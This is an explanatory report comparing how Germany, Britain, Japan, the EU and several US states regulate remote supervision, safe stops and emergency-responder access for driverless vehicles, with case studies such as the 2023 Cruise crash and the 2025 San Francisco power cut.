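In 2021 Germany added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), usually called the AFGBV, sets out the details. A driverless vehicle needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), and its keeper needs a separate approval for the area where it will drive.

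Each vehicle must also have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can remotely deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre. The supervisor doesn't drive. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no driver" and "no remote driving" among the principles of the 2021 law. A separate regulation, the *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* of 2025, covers remote driving.

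The supervisor need not watch constantly, because the Act requires the vehicle to be able to operate without this. Under section 1f, the supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal. The supervisor must then assess a proposed manoeuvre and allow it if it is safe, deactivate the driving function if the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and evaluate warnings about the vehicle's condition. When a vehicle has put itself into the minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps that traffic safety requires.

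Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, sets out what the vehicle must be able to do. It must put itself into the minimal risk condition when

- it could continue only by breaking traffic law;
- the supervisor has ordered a manoeuvre that would endanger people;
- it reaches the limits of its abilities or its approved area, or a fault affects its driving;
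- the supervisor or a passenger deactivates the driving function;
- the radio link to the supervisor breaks, or someone gains unauthorised access to it.

The first trigger, which the Library of Congress (2021) also lists in its summary of the Act, applies even when a lorry is unloading in the lane and a human driver would usually cross a solid line to get past. The driverless vehicle has to stop, suggest a way round and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the suggestion. If the supervisor agrees, the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

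The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse it if it would endanger people. It must not refuse an order to stop, because the supervisor and the passengers must be able to deactivate it at any time. The EU Machinery Regulation treats remote orders to mobile machines similarly. An order to move is worth checking against the vehicle's own sensors because the supervisor's camera picture may be late or incomplete, whereas a mistaken order to stop usually does less harm.

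"Deactivate" is a slightly misleading word here, because the vehicle first brings itself to the minimal risk condition, much as a machine does in a category 1 stop. Cutting the power immediately would leave the car coasting. The ordinance also requires a way for rescuers to shut down the autonomous functions safely and recognisably after a crash, so that the vehicle can't move off by itself while they are cutting someone out of it.

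### Getting a German vehicle moving again

German rules require the supervisor to investigate what triggered the minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and to record the result, before ending it. If the vehicle has no conventional driving controls, it can leave this state only when the supervisor initiates the change. After a defect, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired.

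Someone standing nearby can do this with a remote control, but only at walking pace and from no more than 6 metres away. The manufacturer must make sure the control doesn't work beyond that distance. For anything faster, the vehicle needs a driver's seat.

The ordinance makes an exception for a vehicle that has stopped in a dangerous place. Someone must remove it from the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored driving data. So the latch doesn't delay removing a car from a level crossing.

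The supervisor has the same duty to investigate a stop for a badly parked van as a stop for a failed brake sensor. Investigating the van may take seconds, but the supervisor still has to document it. A busy city service could produce many of these records, and a supervisor filling in the fortieth of the day will probably not investigate very carefully.

### Who may supervise, and who pays

A technical supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training, hold a driving licence for the class of vehicle and count as reliable, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points.

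The supervisor may use helpers if the keeper consents. Helpers need at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade, but no degree. Each year they must repeat the manufacturer's training and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. A helper who releases manoeuvres also needs a driving licence.

In Germany, if a driverless vehicle injures someone, its keeper is liable even without fault, as with an ordinary car, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. This liability is capped at €10 million for injuries caused by automated driving, twice the usual limit. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or intentional breach of duty. The law presumes that the driver of an ordinary car was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that this presumption does not apply to the supervisor.

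In practice the insurer pays and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. This can be hard because proving a software error takes technical data that the insurer often can't get.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

The ordinance sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. It requires the keeper to provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and to justify the staffing when applying for approval.

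A rough calculation shows how quickly the number matters. Suppose each vehicle needs help once every two hours and each call takes 3 minutes on average. With N vehicles, the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ = 3N/120 of the time. If calls arrive at random and vary widely in length, a vehicle waits on average

3 × ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes

before the supervisor gets to it. That is 1 minute with 10 vehicles, 3 minutes with 20 and 9 minutes with 30. The workload has tripled, but the wait has grown ninefold.

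The figures are invented, and the formula treats the calls as independent. A burst water main or a network failure could stop all the vehicles at once (a common-cause failure). If 20 vehicles were handled one after another at 3 minutes each, the last would wait 57 minutes. A fleet with enough supervisors for an ordinary day may therefore have far too few when the city most needs its roads clear.

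Most of these vehicles would already be stationary, so the wait causes obstruction more than collisions. But the Act also requires a vehicle to signal the need for deactivation early enough for the supervisor to respond. How early that is depends on whether the supervisor is already dealing with another vehicle, which the manufacturer cannot know.

### The German reform debate in 2026

The German government's 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, had the stated purpose of moving driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. Five years later, this had hardly begun. The KBA told the parliament's researchers on 27 April 2026 that no Level 4 vehicle in Germany held an operating permit. It had approved about 250 test vehicles for Level 3 or 4, and some 15 trials with buses and shuttles were running. Volkswagen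 and Mercedes-Benz aimed to launch robotaxis that year.

These rules had therefore produced no record from regular service by then. The ordinance requires a technical supervisor to be on site during trials, so the trials provide little evidence of how well one person supervises a fleet remotely.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, contains the most detailed list of proposed changes. Bitkom wants to let an organisation serve as technical supervisor, citing the British licensed operator as a model. Employees would divide the tasks among themselves and be trained for the ones they perform. Bitkom argues that requiring a general engineering degree excludes capable staff, and that such a degree proves little about whether someone can handle a particular driving system.

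The argument against requiring a degree is convincing, since releasing a manoeuvre is closer to a traffic controller's work than to an engineer's. The ordinance partly reflects this by letting helpers without a degree do it. It is less clear whether an organisation should hold the role. A company controls staffing and can pay for mistakes, unlike an employee on a night shift. But naming a person makes it harder for everyone in a control room to assume that somebody else has dealt with an alert. The law could require both a responsible organisation and a named person.

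Bitkom also objects to the phrase "at any time". To get an area approved, the keeper has to prove that someone can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres there at any time, and the authority must revoke the approval if this is no longer guaranteed. Mobile connections drop briefly when a vehicle switches networks, and every such gap breaks the rule if it is read literally.

A self-driving vehicle can brake for a pedestrian without a data link, so a two-second gap in the link does little harm. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 28 metres in that time, and nobody outside can stop it. Bitkom proposes that the requirement should count as met if the operator ensures continuous performance and has suitable backups. That wording sets no maximum gap, so each authority would have to decide the hardest question, how long a gap is acceptable. A limit in seconds, like the one the Machinery Regulation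 requires for remotely driven machines, would be easier to check.

Bitkom proposes that a broken-down driverless vehicle should not have to leave the road immediately if it is safely parked, as with an ordinary car. The existing duty to remove the vehicle applies only where it endangers or obstructs traffic, so the proposal would affect fewer cases than it might seem to.

Bitkom's other proposal is riskier. The KBA may suspend an operating permit while it investigates a suspected fault, and Bitkom wants the agency always to announce a possible revocation first and give the manufacturer time to respond. If the suspicion were right, faulty vehicles would keep driving while the manufacturer responded. Bitkom also asks for a fast appeal with a fixed deadline, which would deal with most of the commercial harm without delaying the suspension.

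A law of 12 May 2026 amended the ordinance, but the supervisor must still be a natural person with the same qualifications. The KBA may now exempt test vehicles from many requirements, but not from the section on trials, which requires a supervisor to be on the spot. A trial permit therefore still does not allow driverless testing.

More changes may follow. The company MOTOR Ai registered its lobbying on a revision of the 2021 law and its ordinance, according to Lobbyregister's *Verordnung zur Genehmigung und zum Betrieb von Kraftfahrzeugen mit autonomer Fahrfunktion* (2026). Lange's *Rückenwind aus Niedersachsen* reports that two states, Lower Saxony and Saarland, want to speed up the move to regular operation through the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states.

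### Britain's two responsible companies

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, gives responsibility to organisations. The authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the "self-driving test", meaning that the vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally.

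A licensed operator must oversee any journey in which nobody in the vehicle is in charge of it, which the Act calls a no-user-in-charge journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This goes further than the German supervisor's duties, most of which begin with a signal from the vehicle. The lack of an alert would not by itself excuse a British operator whose vehicle had stopped communicating.

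Section 1 of the Act also limits how much a company can rely on its remote staff. A vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A vehicle that is safe only because someone in a control room is watching and ready to brake would fail this test. The operator's staff may still help a vehicle that is stuck.

Under the Act, what a vehicle must do when it can't continue depends on its authorisation, rather than on a minimal risk condition set in law as in Germany. The government must set out safety principles for authorisation decisions, and these must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This gives engineers more freedom, but an outsider can't tell from the Act alone what a British vehicle will do when it loses its link.

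The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Officials can also issue compliance notices and fines, and a company that gives false safety information or withholds it may be committing a crime. A suspension removes the legal permission to drive, but it sends no signal to the vehicles. The company still has to recall perhaps several hundred of them, with passengers aboard, and find each one somewhere to stop.

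Police officers can act more immediately, because the Act adapts their existing powers to stop vehicles so that they work without a driver to obey a signal. It also lets them seize and detain automated vehicles in certain cases. Using a vehicle with neither a driver nor a licensed operator is an offence.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay for injuries when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was at fault. The result for the victim is similar to that in Germany.

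Much of this still depends on secondary rules. In December 2025 the government was collecting evidence on how to write the rules for authorisation and operator licensing, and it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody will hold an authorisation or an operator's licence before then. Any limit on the number of vehicles per employee will have to come from the licensing rules.

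The government brought forward its plans for small commercial pilots without a safety driver to spring 2026. Under Part 5 of the Act, permits for automated passenger services replace the normal taxi and bus licences. Taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. The American robotaxi company Waymo had announced plans for London, as had the British developer Wayve, together with Uber.

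### Japan's specified automated operation

Japan's amended Road Traffic Act has allowed "specified automated operation" since 1 April 2023. The term covers driverless operation of a vehicle that can stop itself safely and at once if its equipment fails or it leaves its approved operating conditions. A vehicle that needed a human to stop it in those cases would fall under the rules for ordinary driving.

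The operator applies for a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police. The application includes a plan of the routes, times, equipment and staff. The commission must be satisfied, among other things, that the service won't seriously obstruct other traffic and that it benefits local residents. It asks the mayor about the local benefit and the national transport authorities about the vehicle.

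The operator must appoint and train a specified automated operation supervisor. This person either rides in the vehicle or works remotely with equipment that transmits pictures and sound. A remote supervisor must monitor whether this equipment is working and, if it isn't, immediately take steps to end the operation.

The Japanese supervisor must therefore monitor the link continuously, while the vehicle does the driving. This is a sensible duty because a person who watches a well-driven road for six hours will probably miss the one moment that matters, whereas a frozen picture is easy to notice and a computer can sound an alarm for it.

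Japan's law is also more specific than Germany's and the United Kingdom's about what happens after a stop. The supervisor must check at once whether the vehicle needs attention, for instance because a police officer has given an instruction, an ambulance needs to pass or the vehicle is standing where it may not park. After a crash, the supervisor must alert the fire service, which runs Japan's ambulances, report to the police and send someone to the scene. The operator must have staff available to go, because a person in a control room can't put out a warning triangle or move anyone out of traffic.

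If a service breaks the rules, the commission can give the operator instructions, or suspend or revoke its permit. A local police chief can also suspend a permit provisionally, for up to 30 days, after certain crashes or violations. This separates the urgent decision to suspend a service from the slower decision about whether the operator should keep its permit. The police chief's power is close to the one Bitkom wants Germany to restrict.

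The first permit went to a service in the town of Eiheiji, where small carts follow a buried guide line along a former railway at up to 12 km/h. One supervisor oversees up to three carts. In October 2023, five months after the service began, a cart touched the pedal of a parked bicycle. Nobody was hurt, but the service stayed closed until March 2024.

The cart's image recognition had failed to identify the riderless bicycle, so the supervisor received no alert. All three countries' laws share this weakness. A remote supervisor can help with problems that the vehicle detects, and with a few that are visible on a screen, but can do little about an object two metres ahead that the vehicle has not detected.

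### A blocked lane and a lost link

Suppose a driverless shuttle without a steering wheel is carrying two passengers along a narrow street. A delivery van blocks its lane, the centre line is solid, and then the mobile data link fails.

In Germany the shuttle may not cross the line by itself, so it stops, switches on its hazard lights and prepares a proposal to drive round the van. The link is down, so the proposal doesn't reach the supervisor. A minute later the van drives off, but the shuttle stays stopped because only the supervisor can end the minimal risk condition. The supervisor is also supposed to contact the passengers immediately, which requires a second network or a telephone. If the shuttle is endangering traffic before the link returns, somebody has to go there and move it. Otherwise, when the link returns, the supervisor finds out why the shuttle stopped, records the reason and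 lets it continue.

The link could also fail a few seconds later, after the supervisor has released the manoeuvre and the shuttle is in the oncoming lane. The Act then requires the shuttle to go into the minimal risk condition, but a designer who took this to mean an immediate stop would have misread the law. Stopping in the oncoming lane would be dangerous, and the words "safest possible place" allow the shuttle to finish passing the van first.

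In Britain, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear, so the shuttle could go round the van without asking anyone. If it has no link, its next action depends on its authorisation, which might allow it to continue to the next stop. The operator has to notice that the shuttle has stopped communicating and respond, perhaps by ringing the passengers or sending another van.

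Japanese law also lets a vehicle cross the centre of the road when an obstacle blocks its own side, so the shuttle could pass if its approved conditions cover the manoeuvre. But the supervisor now sees that the monitoring equipment has failed and must end the operation immediately. A stop command sent over the failed connection won't arrive, so the operator needs a second channel or a shuttle that stops itself when the connection drops, and in practice probably both. Once the shuttle has stopped, the supervisor must deal with any obstruction it causes.

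| | Germany | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks after the vehicle | A natural person, the technical supervisor | A licensed company | A supervisor whom the permit holder appoints |
| What must be watched | Nothing constantly; the supervisor responds to signals | The operator must detect problems on the journey | A remote supervisor monitors the monitoring equipment |
| If the link fails | The vehicle goes into the minimal risk condition | Depends on the authorisation | The supervisor must end the operation |
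| Restart | The supervisor investigates first | Left to authorisation and licensing rules | Largely left to the operator's plan |
| Vehicles per supervisor | No fixed limit | No limit in the Act | No fixed limit |
| Who can stop a whole service | KBA or the authority that approved the area | Transport secretary | Public safety commission, or provisionally a police chief |

The German rules are the most precise about the vehicle, and the Japanese rules are the most precise about the minutes after a stop. The British rules are the clearest about which company is responsible for what, but much of the detail is still undecided. In this example, the solid line is a bigger problem in Germany than the lost link. Much of a remote supervisor's workload may come from ordinary traffic rules written for drivers who use their judgement.

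### European and UN rules

A manufacturer that wants to sell the same vehicle in several countries also has to meet international requirements. EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that serve a defined area or run on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking in prepared car parks. A manufacturer can use it for a small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year.

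The EU rules also require the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A remote operator is optional, depending on the manufacturer's safety concept, and the vehicle may leave that condition once its own checks confirm that the cause is gone. Germany's requirement for a human investigation is stricter. EU approval doesn't replace German approval of the operating area, so an EU-approved vehicle still needs a technical supervisor before it can carry passengers in Hamburg.

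The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules already has a regulation for Level 3 systems, and the KBA has approved two systems under it. The forum has also been working on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which it aimed to adopt in June 2026. Bitkom wants German law to adopt the safety test used in that work, the absence of unreasonable risk. The current ordinance requires that a vehicle endanger nobody's life or health, and no car can meet that requirement if it is taken literally.

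Such a regulation would harmonise the rules for vehicles more than the rules for remote supervision. Each country would still decide who may supervise, how many vehicles one person may supervise, and who must go to a vehicle that gets stuck.

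## Stopping and moving robotaxis in the United States

The United States, unlike Germany and Britain, already has a large fleet of robotaxis in regular service, so there is a record of how they stop and what happens next. The biggest operator, Alphabet's Waymo, had about 3,000 cars in early 2026. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, while a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees vehicle safety. Most of the events below happened in California.

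### How a car asks for help

A Waymo car drives itself but contacts a remote assistance agent when its software can't interpret a situation. For example, the software may not be able to distinguish a parked lorry in the lane ahead from one waiting in a queue. The car sends the agent pictures and a question, and the agent answers or suggests a path. The software then determines whether and how to use the reply.

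California distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles' new regulations, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, a remote assistant may give a car information, advice or a new task, or alert it that it needs to stop safely. A remote driver brakes, steers or accelerates in real time. Waymo says its agents only assist. Tesla was the only company to tell the US Senate that its staff can drive a car directly, according to Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*.

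Waymo makes one exception, for cars that have already stopped. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only the company's Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and handles crashes, could move them. The team could prompt a car to creep forward at 2 mph to clear a lane but had never done so in commercial service, according to *Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving*. At that speed, a car takes about 11 seconds to move 10 metres, which is usually far enough to let an ambulance through.

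Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the connection's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Over the slower link, a question and its answer spend about half a second in transit, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres. In a letter, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts cited research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds was enough to make people drive worse. Such a delay matters a great deal for remote steering, but hardly at all when staff are telling a stationary car whether a lane is closed. Markey also complained that no rule set a maximum delay. California's new regulations require companies to state their average and longest delays, and how they tested that their cars can cope with them.

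A wrong answer from an agent is more dangerous than a slow one. Senator Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026, and all of them claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office responded that a federal accident investigation involving a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. The car had stopped for a school bus and sent an agent a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Software can check whether a path that an agent suggests would hit something, but it is much harder for it to check an agent's answer to a question when it could not determine the answer itself.

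### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, and half of the workforce is in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is one agent for every 43 cars, though some will be parked or charging.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't judge whether 70 agents are enough. If all 3,000 cars were driving and each request occupied one agent, 70 agents could help the average car at most 2.3% of the time. If only half the cars were driving, the limit would be 4.7%.

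California legislators considered requiring one remote worker for every five cars, or 600 workers for a fleet of 3,000. California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis of the bill, cites a study by Bogg and Birrell in support. They found that people supervised best with five to seven vehicles. Supervisors could cope with nine for a short time, but with only three they tended to intervene needlessly because they mistook normal driving for a fault. The study tested only the task of watching vehicles, whereas Waymo's agents answer requests, so it is weak evidence for how many agents Waymo needs.

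### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until 2023. The account below draws on the DMV's suspension order and a report Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over out of the traffic, as Cruise had programmed it to do in such cases. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 6 metres, at up to roughly 7 mph, before it stopped again.

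The car was already in the safest state available to it, and it left that state because its software had misidentified what had happened. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, and German law similarly requires a vehicle to stop in the safest possible place. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

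A latch that held the car at its first stop until an agent had looked at the camera images would probably have prevented the dragging, because the agent would probably have seen that a pedestrian was involved. The drawback is that cars would block a lane after every minor collision until an agent was free. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November to change how their software responded to a crash, so that they would stay put in more cases.

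Cruise lost its permits partly because of what it told the regulator. Its staff met DMV officials the day after the crash and played a video of it. The DMV said it saw the crash only up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had meant to show the whole video but that a poor internet connection had probably prevented it. Cruise employees who knew about the dragging did not mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings.

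On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, saying that the cars posed an unreasonable risk and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country. In 2024, it admitted filing a false report with NHTSA and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the same year.

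At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It could not ban the pull-over manoeuvre or night driving while letting the rest of the service continue.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. The company later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but had sometimes requested confirmation from a human agent before crossing. So many requests came in at once that responses were delayed, and cars stood at junctions waiting.

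Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and were on hold for 53 minutes during one of those calls. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. A press release from Senator Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the figure as "approximately 1,500 Waymo vehicles", but the committee counted stops, and one car could stop many times. 1,500 cars would have been half of Waymo's national fleet.

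A rough model shows how a fleet gets stuck. Suppose 600 cars are driving in the dark area, each needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving, and each answer takes an agent 2 minutes. If 40 agents are available, they can deal with 20 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every

600 / 20 = 30 minutes.

In those 30 minutes, the car drives for 10, waits for 18 and gets help for 2. At any moment, about 360 cars are stopped in the street waiting for an agent. On an ordinary day, with one request per car every two hours, only about ten of the 40 agents would be busy, so the staffing would look generous.

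Doubling the number of agents would cut the wait to 3 minutes, halving the number of requests would cut it to 8, and doing both would nearly eliminate it. Extra agents would sit idle the rest of the year, so a company has good reason to reduce requests first. Waymo took this approach, saying it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The drawback is that a person checks fewer of the crossings. Setting a trip limit involves the same trade-off, with spurious trips corresponding to the cars' needless requests.

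Other fleets have stopped for different reasons. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked streets in the city's North Beach district, and the company blamed a music festival that had overloaded the mobile network. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and local police blamed a system failure. All three were common-cause failures. Human drivers are very unlikely to all stop at once for the same reason, but robotaxis can because they share software and a network.

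### When the safe state is in the way

California's regulations define the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces "the risk of a crash". A robotaxi stopped across the entrance to a fire station may meet this definition, which leaves out the harm a stopped car does by being in the way. Fire and ambulance crews complain mostly about that harm.

A fire engine may be unable to get around a car on a street with vehicles parked on both sides. Crews also need room to lay hoses and set up ladders, and an ambulance needs to get close to the patient. When a human driver is in the way, crews shout or wave until the driver moves over. Even a short delay can matter, because the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by very roughly a tenth with every minute without a defibrillator.

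In August 2025, a driverless car got stuck beside a burning grass field near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, and nobody could redirect it. Senator Cortese's office says a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. Stopping there put the car and anyone inside it at risk from the fire.

But sometimes responders need the car to stay where it is. Firefighters freeing someone from underneath it must be certain that it won't pull over the way the Cruise car did. Responders therefore need to be able to hold a car still, have it moved to a place they choose, and move it themselves if the remote agent is busy or the link is down. The emergency stop button in machinery law provides only the first of these.

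A police officer or firefighter with access to a robotaxi can drive it away if it has a steering wheel. Waymo's cars have a manual override for this purpose. Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, builds robotaxis without steering wheels, so crews would have to put one into neutral and push it.

### Crash statistics and blocked ambulances

The companies' best argument is their crash record. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kind of roads. Waymo has an interest in the result, but the study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and the difference is large.

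According to the Assembly's transportation committee, all companies together have reported to NHTSA 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths since 2021. Without the number of miles driven, these counts can't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers. They also include crashes that other drivers caused. In an analysis of California reports from 2018 to 2022, 58% of driverless cars' crashes were rear-end collisions.

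These statistics would not record an ambulance that arrived four minutes late because a robotaxi was blocking the street. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority described unplanned stops that lasted from minutes to hours. The reports it had probably covered a fraction of these stops, since many happened late at night with few people around to call. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported the same complaints three years later, when a city supervisor proposed local fines.

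Both sides can be right, because a fleet may prevent many injuries in traffic and still delay help for a few people who badly need it. The crash record is a strong reason not to take the whole fleet off the road over blocked streets, but it doesn't justify leaving them blocked, because a company can get its cars out of the way without making them drive any worse. There is no good count of the delays yet, but the DMV's new regulations should help by requiring companies to report how often their cars become immobilised.

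### California's rules since July 2026

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), took effect on 1 July 2026. It came from a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, and applies to cars without a human operator on board. The company must

- run a free telephone line for emergency officials and have a person answer within 30 seconds who knows the situation of all its cars on public roads;
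- fit each car with a voice link through which an official standing beside it can reach a person within 30 seconds;
- give that person the ability to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs;
- give police and firefighters access to the manual override, if the car has one, and train them to use it.

The listed abilities are joined by "or", so read literally, a company whose staff could only immobilise a car might claim to comply, although the problem is usually that the car is already immobile. The section also sets a 30-second limit for answering the phone but no limit for moving the car, so an agent who answers after 20 seconds and then takes half an hour to move the car has met the 30-second rule.

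The DMV may not renew or reinstate a company's permit, or let the company expand its service, unless the company certifies that it meets these requirements. Lorries are exempt from the rules on voice links and overrides.

Officials can also send an emergency geofencing message, which names a place and orders a company's cars to leave it or stay away. The company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. A car averaging 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so one ten streets away could reach the scene before it gets the order. The order expires after a set time unless an official extends it, whereas a latching emergency stop holds until someone resets it. If crews are too busy to extend the order, robotaxis may start driving up to them again.

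The law requires that cars be directed to leave the area, but it sets no deadline for them to be gone. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of the area to match the statute after comments that the draft went further than the law. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) nevertheless says that cars inside the area must exit, and that violations can lead to restrictions or suspension. An order to leave won't move a car that has stalled or is waiting for an agent.

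Police can now send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars appears to break a traffic rule. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV, which previously had to either do nothing or shut a company down, can now restrict a fleet's size or where, when, how fast and in what weather it operates.

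Three days after the rules took effect, dozens of Waymos stood motionless in San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the mayor then asked state regulators for stronger oversight. A telephone line doesn't help much with gridlock, because even an attentive agent can't move a car that is blocked by traffic.

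### Fines after thirty minutes

A second Californian bill, Senate Bill 1246, became law on 30 September 2026 but doesn't apply until 1 July 2028. Cities supported it because companies had no duty to send anyone when a car crashed or blocked a road, so police and firefighters had to deal with it (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for the League of California Cities).

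The enacted text, summarised in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to dispatch a local technician immediately after a crash or at an official's request. The DMV must issue guidelines on how soon the technician should arrive. If a fleet-wide failure may create a hazard, the company must tell the affected cities the location and condition of its cars, and send technicians to any it can't recover remotely. If a commercial car has no manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it into neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off and keep it still until the official says otherwise. The last option is a latch controlled by the responder, and it would have suited the Cruise crash.

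A court can impose civil penalties when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, but only if a city attorney or county counsel sues. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports penalties of up to $10,000. Half an hour is a long time in an emergency, and $10,000 is little for a company of Alphabet's size. The published response times may put more pressure on companies, because the DMV can use them when it decides on permits.

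The May version of the bill was much stricter. It had the ratio of one remote worker to five cars, and it would have given a company five minutes to clear a drivable car from a traffic lane. It also required remote assistants to live in the United States and hold a Californian driving licence. The final law requires only remote drivers to be in the country, and their licence must be valid in California. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted legislators to wait until the July rules had taken effect. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment on the April draft from a free-market think tank, objected to the draft's use of rigid rules instead of performance standards.

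The transportation committee shared some of these doubts. It thought the five-minute limit was unrealistic in city traffic and warned that federal law might preempt state rules on the design of a manual override. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) pointed out that the draft's definition of a fleetwide emergency covered any fault that could affect several cars. Dispatchers might then receive so many minor notices that they would miss the serious ones, just as chemical plant operators can miss an important alarm among a dozen others.

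Dropping the staffing ratio was reasonable, given the evidence for it. The replacement requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. More capacity would not have solved the problem Waymo described in the December power cut, which was that remote staff could not answer the cars' requests fast enough. The requirement also depends on how a company estimates the maximum. If the estimate is based on the busiest ordinary evening, demand in the next blackout will exceed it.

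### Texas and Washington

A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get the state's authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially, and to have a plan for how emergency crews should deal with them. The requirement was due to apply from 28 May 2026. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new regulations to cases in which robotaxis blocked first responders.

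On 8 July 2026, NHTSA gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions to what it called a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews, according to *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026). The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said cars had got in the way of fire and ambulance crews, entered places where these crews were working, and missed signs of an emergency such as flares, smoke and flashing lights. NHTSA specified no penalties. Its complaint concerns the first step in the stop function, recognising the emergency. A car that doesn't recognise a fire won't respond to it by stopping, turning round or contacting a person, so telephone lines and technicians come in only after that step.

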